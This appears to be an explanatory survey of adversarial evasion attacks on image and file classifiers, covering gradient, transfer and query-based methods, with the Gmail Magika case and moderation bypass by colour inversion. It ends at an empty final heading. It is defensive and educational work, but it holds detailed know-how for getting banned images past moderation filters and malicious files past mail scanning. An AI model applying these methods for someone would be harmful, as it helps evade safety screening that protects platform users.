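# Do Real Attackers Compute Gradients? Simple Image Edits and Gradient-Based Attacks on Image Classifiers

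## Image classifiers, evasion and what an attacker can know

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "nudity". Social networks use classifiers to screen uploads, and security companies use them to recognise fake login pages. People can sometimes make a classifier return the wrong label by altering the picture. Most research on such alterations concerns attackers who use a model's inner workings to calculate the change. It is disputed whether attackers outside the laboratory do this.

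Someone who wants to get a pornographic picture past a platform's automated filter could obtain that filter, or a similar one, and use a computer to find changes in pixel brightness that nobody would notice but that change the filter's decision. They could also invert the colours, which requires no knowledge of the filter. Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Inversion subtracts each number from 255, so a dark blue pixel of (20, 30, 90) becomes a pale yellow one of (235, 225, 165). The result looks like a photographic negative, but viewers can still tell what it shows. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested inversion and six other ordinary edits on three commercial moderation services, and inversion got some pornographic pictures past all three.

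### From pixels to a verdict

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, $x$, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. The classifier is usually a neural network, which passes the list through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each possible label. The fixed multipliers in these layers are the network's weights, $\theta$. The whole classifier is a function $f$ that maps $x$ to a label.

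Commercial services leave customers different amounts of the work of turning scores into decisions. OpenAI's omni-moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag along with a confidence score for each category of harm. Amazon Rekognition returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and Google's SafeSearch returns a likelihood in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon and Google give no single verdict of safe or unsafe, so Alecci and colleagues set their own threshold. They counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any moderation label or if Google rated at least one relevant category "likely" or higher. The attacker only has to bring the result below the threshold, so a picture can get through even if the classifier still gives it a fairly high score for nudity.

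The loss, written $\ell(x, y, \theta)$, measures how wrong the classifier is on a given picture, where $y$ is the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the total loss over many labelled pictures. A procedure called backpropagation finds which way to adjust them by working backwards from the loss through the layers and calculating how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly.

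An attacker who has the weights can run the same procedure with them held fixed and continue it through to the pixels. The attacker needs the weights for this calculation, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$. The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. From these rates, the attacker can tell which values to raise and which to lower.

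*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a very simple classifier to explain why this works so well. Suppose a filter multiplies each colour value $x_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to get a total $z$, and converts $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the picture is unsafe. For a picture that really is unsafe, the loss is $-\ln p$ and its gradient has the entries $-(1-p)\,w_i$. If the attacker can change each value by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to lower every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raise every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The total then falls by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

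The effect is large with made-up but reasonable numbers. Let $n$ be 150,528, $m$ be 0.01 and $\epsilon$ be 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. The total then falls by 5.9. A picture that started at $z = 3$, a 95% probability of "unsafe", ends at $-2.9$, or about 5%, and no colour value has moved by more than one step. If the attacker had moved each value up or down by the same amount at random, the effects would have nearly cancelled. With all the weights about $m$ in size, the total would typically have shifted by only 0.015.

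Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to hold. Experiments on handwritten digits support this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, optimised against the classifier, reduced that share to zero. An attacker who must keep the change very small therefore has good reason to want a gradient. This argument does not apply to colour inversion, which is a very large change to the pixels.

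### Evasion, adversarial examples and threat models

Both routes open to the uploader are evasion attacks, which change an input at the time of use so that a trained system mislabels it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) defines evasion in much the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training.

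The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Much of the literature reserves this term for pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before an attacker made tiny changes to them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. For content moderation, the natural meaning lies between the two and covers any input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, but in which people still see the same content. An inverted photograph fits this meaning, but a completely blacked-out one does not, because its content is no longer visible and nobody gains anything by getting it past the classifier.

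A classifier can be called secure or insecure only with respect to a specified attacker. Security researchers call the description of that attacker a threat model, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists its usual parts as the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

The uploader needs only an untargeted attack, in which any verdict other than "unsafe" will do. A person who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for a particular colleague needs a targeted attack, which must produce one specific wrong label. The attacker's knowledge is what they have learned about the training data, the features the model uses and the algorithm, including the weights where they are available.

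Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as how many test pictures they can submit and how far they can alter the one they care about. Laboratory studies usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, the $\epsilon$ of the worked example. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody could detect even beside the original from changes that only preserve the content. Their example of the second kind is a pirated boxing match, whose viewers tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. The uploader has similar freedom, because the audience never sees the original picture and has no reason to mind a strange colour scheme.

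An attacker's strategy is how they act, given their goal, knowledge and power. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, formulates it as an optimisation problem in which the attacker picks, from all the modifications within their power, the one that best serves their goal, judged by what they know. This is a convenient idealisation for a defender preparing for the worst. But an attacker can also have a strategy without optimising anything, such as inverting an image's colours because that worked last week.

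Apruzzese and colleagues add that these four parts usually describe the attacker's relation to a model, whereas real attackers face a whole system, which also prepares the image before the model receives it and runs further checks afterwards. An attacker who knows every weight but not how the platform prepares an upload has limited knowledge of the system.

### Levels of access

Attackers with full knowledge are usually called "white-box" and those with little or none "black-box", but these terms have caused much confusion. NIST defines white-box knowledge to include the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that calls an attacker without the training data white-box, and another that calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". Black-box attackers vary even more. In one paper they have no data to build their own model, and in another they start with models already trained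 for the same task as the target.

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) describe attacks by their inputs, which is clearer. They write $A$ for the procedure that produces the change to a picture and list all the procedure's inputs in brackets.

- $A(x, \theta)$: the picture and the target's weights. The attacker can calculate exact gradients. This is the white-box case.
- $A(x, f)$: the picture and the target's answers. The attacker submits pictures and observes what comes back, which may be scores or only a final label.
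- $A(x, T)$: the picture and a transformation $T$ that someone has trained beforehand to cause errors. $T$ can be a large neural network. Warnecke and Rieck's own version is a filter of three by three numbers for each colour channel, which changes each pixel according to its neighbours in a single pass.
- $A(x)$: the picture alone. Colour inversion belongs here, as does blurring.

An attacker who can see only a model's outputs can still estimate a gradient if those outputs include scores. They raise one colour value slightly and submit the picture, lower the same value and submit it again, then divide the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two colour values. The simplest method repeats this for all 150,528 values, which takes 301,056 submissions for one estimate. NIST names the number of queries as the main difficulty for attacks of this kind. Many deployed systems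 reveal less than a score to outsiders. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when ordinary users may not learn whether it reacted to them, when, or why. For example, someone whose post disappears two days later cannot tell which check removed it.

This scheme has no separate entry for one common method. An attacker without the target's weights may train or download a substitute, a different model that does the same job, calculate gradients on it, and hope that the resulting picture also fools the target. Warnecke and Rieck count this among the black-box attacks, which fairly describes what the attacker knows about the target. The calculation is still the one in $A(x, \theta)$, with the substitute's weights in place of the target's.

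### Three senses of "computing gradients"

Whether real attackers compute gradients has no single answer, because an attacker who uses a substitute model computes gradients of the substitute but not of the target. "No gradient of any model" is a much stronger description, which rules out substitutes and most transformations prepared in advance. Warnecke and Rieck, for example, needed access to a model's weights to find the numbers in their filter, even though nobody needs the weights to apply it.

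An attacker can also use gradients that someone else computed. Suppose a stranger publishes such a filter and the uploader runs a picture through it. The uploader has computed no gradient and may not know what one is, but the stranger used gradients to set every number in the filter. If the stranger trained the filter on the same model that the platform uses, those gradients came from the target model.

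| What goes into the attack | Gradient of the target? | Gradient of any model? | Computed by the person attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights, $A(x, \theta)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A substitute's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target's answers, $A(x, f)$ | Estimated, in some methods | Estimated, in some methods | Estimated, in some methods |
| Transformation trained beforehand, $A(x, T)$ | Only if its maker had the target's weights | Usually, in the making | Not if someone else made it |
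| Picture alone, $A(x)$ | No | No | No |

Real incidents provide better evidence for some of these columns than for others. The weights of a commercial filter are normally secret, so an outsider is unlikely to have had the target's exact gradient. It is far harder to establish what the attacker did on their own computer. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and thought gradient methods were an unlikely explanation, but conceded that only the attacker could say for certain. Warnecke and Rieck point out that the edges in a picture, which a textbook filter from the 1970s can find without any model, overlap noticeably with the regions that matter most to a network's output. An edit can therefore resemble a gradient attack even if no one has computed a gradient.

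### Where the dispute comes from

Researchers had fooled spam filters with altered messages by 2004, but the gradient became the standard tool after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Both groups had full access to the model. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. Apruzzese and colleagues, in a December 2022 preprint published in 2023, turned the objection into a claim about what attackers do, and their title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", has become a slogan well outside image classification. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to it by considering an attacker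 who tries random changes and keeps the best, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection. In July 2026 Alecci and colleagues published an audit that returned the argument to images, using edits that involve no gradient in any of the three senses.

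## Attacks that use a gradient, from the target or from a substitute

An attacker who has calculated a gradient still has to use it to alter the picture. The rates in the gradient are exact only for the original picture and become less accurate as the picture changes. The simplest gradient attack ignores this and changes the picture in one large step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the rates after each one.

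### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, in the same 2014 paper that made the linear argument. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a comparison of more than a hundred attacks, give a formula that in the notation used so far reads

$$x^{adv} = \Pi_\epsilon\{\,x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y, \theta))\,\}$$

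The attacker works through it from the inside outwards:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the correct label $y$.
2. Keep only the sign of each rate: $+1$ if raising the value raises the loss, $-1$ if lowering it does.
3. Multiply the signs by the budget $\epsilon$ and add them to the picture.
4. Pull back any value that has left the permitted range. The symbol $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for this correction.

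Step 2 discards the size of every rate because the budget limits each colour value separately, so moving one value by less than the limit does not let another move further. Suppose three values have rates of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.01. FGSM moves all three by the full 0.01, and the loss should rise by 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.02 + 0.3), or 0.0112. If the attacker instead moved the first value by 0.01 and the others in proportion to their rates, the rise would be only about 0.0091. A picture has many thousands of values with small rates, so the difference adds up.

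For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the label they want and subtracts the signs, which makes that label more likely.

### Projected gradient descent

One large step relies on the rates staying roughly the same all the way to the edge of the budget. In a deep network they often do not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and takes a fresh gradient each time:

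$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y, \theta))\,\}$$

The loop starts from the original picture, $x_0 = x$, or from a random point within the budget. Wang and colleagues start from the original picture and call the method I-FGSM, where "I" stands for "iterative". The word "descent" is a little confusing because the attacker increases the loss, but this is the same as descending its negative.

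In their tests the budget is 16/255, so each colour value may change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attack takes ten steps of 1.6. A value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. If the first four gradients raise it, it reaches 106.4, and if the fifth has the opposite sign, it moves back down. The correction $\Pi_\epsilon$ matters more with larger steps. If a step of 4 pushes a value from 116 to 120, the correction returns it to 116.

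Wang and colleagues ran both attacks against ResNet-50, a widely used network, on 1,000 photographs in the style of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. With the same budget, the network mislabelled 49.2% of the photographs after FGSM and 99.6% after the ten-step version. On a linear classifier the two attacks would have given the same result, because the signs of the rates never change there and ten steps of 1.6 end where one step of 16 does. The gap of about fifty points therefore comes from the network's nonlinearity.

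### What the gradient saves

The linear filter from the earlier example shows most clearly how much a gradient helps an attacker. The filter leans towards "unsafe" as long as its total $z$ is above zero, so $z$ is the margin that the attacker has to remove. A change $\delta$ to the picture shifts the total by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of each weight times the change to its colour value.

Suppose now that the attacker wants to keep the overall length of the change small. The length, $\|\delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, also called the L2 norm. A change of a given length shifts the total most when it points directly against the weights, and the shift is then $\|w\|$ times the length. The shortest change that reaches the boundary thus has length

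$$\|\delta\|_{best} = \frac{z}{\|w\|}$$

An attacker without a gradient might add random noise, which shifts the total by zero on average. If the noise has length $r$ and the picture has $d$ colour values, the standard deviation of the shift is $r\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$. Because $d is large, the shift closely follows a bell curve. If the noise is $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best change, the standard deviation is exactly $z$. The attacker then needs a shift of at least one standard deviation in the right direction, which happens about 16% of the time. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so this noise is about 388 times as long as the best change.

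With the earlier numbers, a margin of 3 and every weight 0.01 in size, $\|w\|$ is 3.88 and the best change has length 0.77. Spread evenly over the image, this change moves each value by half the smallest step an image file can store. Noise 388 times as long would typically move each value by 197 steps out of 255, so most values would reach pure black or pure white and little of the picture would survive. Noise of any strength is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so its success rate on a linear classifier never exceeds one half.

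Real networks differ from this picture because their boundaries curve and a photograph may have hundreds of wrong labels around it, each with its own boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi and colleagues showed that random noise must still be longer than the best change by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, provided that the boundaries between pairs of labels are flat enough. Because this condition applies to two labels at a time, the result holds even though the full boundary around a label may have sharp corners where several of these surfaces meet.

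The same analysis covers an attacker who can search for the best change but only within $k$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$. With one direction, the change is just random noise. With 1% of the directions, about 1,500 for our picture, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the best one, but 39 times shorter than random noise would have to be. This helps to explain why attackers with partial information about a model can succeed without the exact gradient.

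The linear argument roughly agrees with the experiment on handwritten digits from the previous section. Those pictures have 784 values, so the argument predicts a factor of about 28, and the factor in the experiment was about 16. The comparison is loose because the noise fooled the classifier less often than the optimised changes did.

### How an attacker comes to hold the weights

Warnecke and Rieck call access to a model's weights a strong assumption for real attacks, and for most commercial services it is. But some developers publish their weights, and if a company's filter runs a published model unchanged, attackers can download the same model. An app that classifies pictures on the phone itself has to include the weights, so the phone's owner can look for them in the app's files, although encryption may make this laborious. Weights can also leak through a break-in or an employee.

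The attacker also has to know that the target uses the same weights they have. If a company has trained a published model further on its own data, the weights differ, and the public version is a substitute, though probably a good one.

### Gmail's file-type model

The best-documented case of a deployed system with public weights comes from malware detection. Google released Magika, a neural network that recognises file types, as open source and also used it inside Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked it with Google's permission. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

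Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too many computing resources, so Gmail first uses a quick scanner to look for known signatures. Magika and some simpler tools then identify the file type and pass the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

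The team guessed that Gmail ran the same weights as the public release and confirmed it by sending samples through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version's. They could then calculate exact gradients on their own machines. Files are harder to adjust than images, because changing a byte by one may completely change its meaning, while changing a colour value from 100 to 101 is barely visible. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose which bytes to change. It picks the bytes with the largest gradient entries, tries replacement values for them, runs each candidate file through Magika and keeps the best, then repeats the process from that file. Two members of the team, Nasr and Carlini, had earlier helped to develop this method, called greedy coordinate gradient, to attack language models.

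Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file: 512 from the start, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end. On a test set of 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 types, changing fewer than three bytes fooled it on more than half of the files, and changing ten fooled it on nearly all. These tests did not require the altered files to still work. Later tests changed only bytes that can be altered without harm, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. Across seven common formats, changing 13 of these bytes succeeded at least 90% of the time.

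Nasr and colleagues also got one malicious PDF through the whole of Gmail to a second account of their own. In addition to using a gradient, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, altered it to confuse the older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, could still open the file normally. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the ending. This demonstration with one file gives no success rate for the whole pipeline.

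The attacker without gradients in the paper's appendix differs from the gradient-guided one only in choosing its candidate changes at random, much as software testers feed a program random inputs to make it crash. Trying more candidates at each step helped the gradient-guided attacker up to about 8,000, then made little difference because the gradient had already identified the bytes that mattered.

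Without the gradient's shortlist, a random search would need more trials, but the model is small enough to make them practical. There are 1,536 positions and 255 alternative values for each, so 391,680 runs cover every possible one-byte change. An attacker who did this ten times, keeping the best change each time, would need about four million runs, which one computer can manage. At each step, the attacker would find a change at least as good as any on the gradient's shortlist. In this case the copy of the model was more useful than the gradient, because it allowed unlimited trials that Gmail never saw.

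### Attacking a substitute

An attacker without the target's weights can use the gradient of a substitute model instead. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, report that around 30 to 70% of adversarial examples made this way fooled the target in earlier studies.

To build a substitute, the uploader from the previous section could collect a few thousand pictures that a strict filter would block and a few thousand that it would pass, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Downloading an open nudity detector would be quicker. The uploader then runs an attack such as PGD on the substitute until it classifies the picture as safe, checks that the picture still looks right, and uploads it. The platform sees nothing unusual before the upload.

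Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow suggested that the two models must have similar decision boundaries. Katzir and Elovici point to later findings that fit this poorly. For instance, success rates change when the substitute and the target swap roles, although similarity should work equally in both directions. They conclude that transfer depends only on where the target's boundary lies relative to the particular picture and its altered version. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of transfer and does not help predict how often transfer will occur.

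The linear example gives a better feel for it. Let the target have weights $w$ and the substitute weights $v$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient moves against $v$, and only the part of that movement that lies along $w$ counts. The change needed to cross the target's boundary is

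$$\frac{z}{c\,\|w\|}$$

or $1/c$ times the best length. A substitute with a cosine of just 0.1 seems useless, yet it costs the attacker only a factor of ten. A random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/388$ in size, which brings back the earlier factor.

Google could keep a private version of Magika in Gmail and leave the public one online, where attackers could use it as a substitute. Nasr and colleagues tested how different the private version would have to be to resist such attacks. In the simplest case, it had the same design and similar training data but a different random start. Examples made on one such model by changing ten bytes fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the exact weights. The attacker could close most of this gap by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them together. Attacks transferred less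 well when the private model had a different design or read different parts of the file. When only the parts of the file differed, however, using up to 4,096 substitutes still raised the success rate above 90%.

They also tried to lower the cosine directly by training the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's. This worked against an attacker with one substitute, but much less well against an attacker who trained many in the same way.

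The defence that finally held up uses a secret key. The private model scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before processing them, so a small change to the file spreads in a way that an attacker without the key cannot predict. Even with 512 substitutes, an attacker had to alter 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail. Someone who obtained the key and the weights could still defeat it, and altering a large number of bytes at random could also work in some cases. Nasr and colleagues do not know whether the idea would carry over to harder tasks. There is good reason to doubt that it would work for photographs, because image classifiers depend on how neighbouring pixels fit together, and scrambling destroys that structure.

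### How well pictures transfer

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest tests on images. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks without access to those networks. Those included VGG-16 and Inception-v3, which are convolutional networks like ResNet-50 and classify an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. They also included ViT and Swin, which are vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates the patches to each other.

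The ten-step attack transferred less well than the single-step attack, FGSM. It fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Over ten gradient steps, the attack becomes fitted to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Most later methods try to prevent this overfitting.

The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps according to the sign of the total:

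$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y, \theta)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y, \theta)\|_1}$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and the division stops a single large gradient from dominating. A direction that appears only once has little influence on the total. DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient, so that the change cannot depend on exact pixel positions. MEF looks for an altered picture whose close neighbours also have a high loss, because a small difference between two networks should then matter less. OPS calculates gradients through many randomly chosen edits and small random changes.

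| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

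Using several substitutes helps with images, as it does with files. Using four convolutional networks at once as substitutes raised the momentum attack's success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin.

When Wang and colleagues tested attacks under the same conditions, several newer ones did worse than a 2021-era refinement of the momentum method. They had apparently looked like improvements because their inventors compared them with weaker attacks. An attacker who picks a recent method at random may therefore do no better than with an old one.

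Targeted attacks transfer much less reliably than untargeted ones. The SU method made ResNet-50 give the chosen wrong label every time, but ViT gave it for only 0.9% of the pictures. L2T, the most successful targeted attack based on transforming the picture, reached 41.5% on ViT. The person who wants a face-recognition system to identify them as a particular colleague therefore has a much harder task than the uploader, who only needs a picture not to be labelled "unsafe".

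The high success rates in the table count every altered picture that the target mislabels, including those it would have got wrong anyway. The networks also share one set of labels and learned them from much the same photographs. A commercial filter has its own labels, training pictures and way of preparing an upload, any of which could lower the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the filter's. The DUMB experiments, discussed below with ordinary image edits, deliberately vary this kind of match between substitute and target.

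### When the attacker has only one try

The table gives averages over 1,000 pictures, and Katzir and Elovici argue that an average is little help to an attacker who cares about a single picture. They describe a traveller who wants to walk through an airport without its face-recognition system identifying them. The traveller can test a disguise on a substitute at home but gets one attempt at the airport. They argue that an 80% chance of success would not be enough, because nobody would accept a 20% chance of detection. A state-sponsored spy who has spent months preparing an operation faces the same problem.

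Katzir and Elovici tested whether an attacker with nearly full knowledge of the targets can tell in advance which adversarial examples will transfer to them. In the first experiment, the substitute and 100 target networks had the same design and were trained on the same handwritten digits from a standard collection. They differed only in their random starting weights. Katzir and Elovici took 1,000 digits and used the substitute to make 100 adversarial versions of each. On average, a version fooled only 8% of the targets, and only 2% gave it the same wrong label as the substitute did. With small colour photographs and a larger network, the averages rose to 36% and 23%.

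A third experiment compared two substitutes that again differed only in their starting weights. Excluding examples that fooled no target from either substitute, the transfer outcome was the same for both substitutes only 27% of the time. In the fourth experiment, the targets were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. Transfer rose to 74%, but an example's success against the neural networks was only weakly correlated with its success against the forests (0.24).

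These results show convincingly that testing an attack on one substitute cannot guarantee success on a particular target. The low averages are less informative, because Katzir and Elovici deliberately chose an attack that stops just past the substitute's boundary. In the linear example, such a change is too short by a factor of $1/c$ for any target with the same margin, so we should expect most of these examples to fail. A real attacker would use the whole budget. None of the four experiments lets the attacker optimise against several substitutes at once, although doing so made a large difference for Magika.

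How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what failure costs. If a success is worth $G$, a failure costs $C$ and the chance of success is $p$, an attempt pays on average when

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,C$$

When $p$ is 80%, the gain must be more than a quarter of the loss, and a traveller who expects to be arrested may well decide that it isn't. At 8%, the gain must be more than 11.5 times the loss. An uploader who loses only a minute and a throwaway account can still easily meet that condition, but it becomes harder to meet if the platform reports uploaders to the police or requires an identity document for each new account.

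An attacker who loses little by failing can also try again, but repeated attempts on the same picture are far from independent. In the first experiment, different alterations of the same digit had very similar success rates, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all digits. Some pictures transfer well and most hardly transfer at all. If attempts were independent, 28 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success at a rate of 8%, and six would be enough at 36%. In practice, an uploader who keeps altering one picture in the same way may never get it through. Someone with a hundred different pictures, who does not mind which of them appear, can expect about eight to pass even at the lowest rate.

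Katzir and Elovici say that attackers who are sensitive to failure can be disregarded, and also that transfer poses little threat to real systems in general. Their experiments support something close to the first claim. The second does not follow, because spammers and people who upload banned pictures can tolerate failing most of the time.

Even a cautious attacker may be able to test an attack before using it. Nasr and colleagues sent their PDF to a second account of their own to see whether it arrived. Anyone can do the same with two accounts on a public mail service, and send the file to the real victim only once it gets through. Someone planning to walk through an airport can't test an attack this way.

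## Attacks that use only the system's answers

An attacker who can test altered pictures on the target system can use each result to choose the next alteration. This requires neither the target's weights nor a substitute model, and the attacker doesn't have to rely on a picture that fools one model also fooling another. The drawback is the number of trials, which depends on what the system returns. A score shows whether a small change helped even when the verdict stays the same, but if the system returns only a label, the attacker learns something new only when the picture crosses the decision boundary.

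### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct approach is to estimate the gradient one colour value at a time, as outlined earlier. Let $p(x)$ be the score that the system returns for the picture's present label, and let $e_i$ be a change of 1 in colour value $i$ and nothing elsewhere. The attacker picks a small number $h$ and calculates

$$\hat g_i = \frac{p(x + h e_i) - p(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

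Each entry takes two queries, so a full estimate for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 301,056. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) wanted to attack Inception-v3, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. A full estimate for that network takes 536,406 queries, and an attack such as PGD needs a new estimate for every step.

The attack needed fewer queries for two reasons. It estimated 128 randomly chosen entries of the gradient at a time and changed the corresponding values immediately, rather than estimating the whole gradient first. It also restricted the change to a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarged to fit the picture, which left 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. With a limit of 1,500 rounds, each run estimated at most 192,000 entries, which takes 384,000 queries. The attack changed the label of 88.9% of 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly.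 An attack with the exact gradient succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large.

A targeted attack took far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel on which the attack that used fewer queries had failed, and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano. They had to refine the pattern in stages to 128 by 128 pixels, and first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

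In these experiments, the researchers ran the model on their own computer, so they could choose $h$ freely. They set it to 0.0001, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store colours in much larger steps of 1/255, so an attacker who has to upload such files can't submit changes that small. Noise in the scores is a bigger problem, because the formula divides by $2h$. With this $h$, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two scores becomes an error of 5 in the gradient entry. A service can exploit this by adding a little random noise to each picture before classifying it.

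When the scores are exact, the measured gradient can be much more useful than one from a substitute model. On small colour photographs, ZOO's untargeted attack always succeeded. Chen and colleagues also trained a substitute on the target's answers. Examples made on the substitute with FGSM fooled the target 76.1% of the time, while examples made with a method that changes the picture less fooled it only 25.3% of the time.

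### Measuring many values at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made the estimate much cheaper by changing the whole picture in each query. The attacker draws a pattern of random noise $u_i$, adds a faint copy of it to the picture, subtracts the same copy from the original, and compares the two scores. After $m$ such pairs, the estimate is

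$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[p(x+\sigma u_i) - p(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the score count positively, and patterns that lower it count negatively. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the signs of $\hat g$.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 altered copies, or 25 pairs, for each estimate. This seems far too few for 268,203 unknown values. For a linear filter with $d$ colour values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

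$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d}}$$

With 25 pairs, the cosine is only about 0.01. But each step uses new patterns, so the errors largely cancel while the useful parts add up. A run of 11,550 queries uses 5,775 pairs. If the attacker added up all the estimates, the cosine would reach about 0.15, and the change would be about seven times as long as the smallest possible one, which is good enough for an attacker who can accept a larger change.

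In a test on Inception-v3, the attack needed a median of 11,550 queries. It tried to make the classifier give each of 1,000 pictures a randomly chosen wrong label, without changing any colour value by more than 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures.

Many services list scores only for the most likely labels, so an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers to be labelled "dog" has no "dog" score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of a dog. They altered it in stages to look more like the photograph of skiers, each time going as far as they could while keeping "dog" on the list. Between stages, they used estimated gradients to raise the "dog" score again. When they could see only the top label and its score, the attack succeeded for 93.6% of pictures and took a median of 49,624 queries.

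They also tried it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose full list of labels they did not know. The altered picture still looked like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" as its top label with a score of 91%. They allowed the picture to change twice as much as in their laboratory tests. The result shows that the method can work on a deployed service, but one picture is not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

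### Random search on scores

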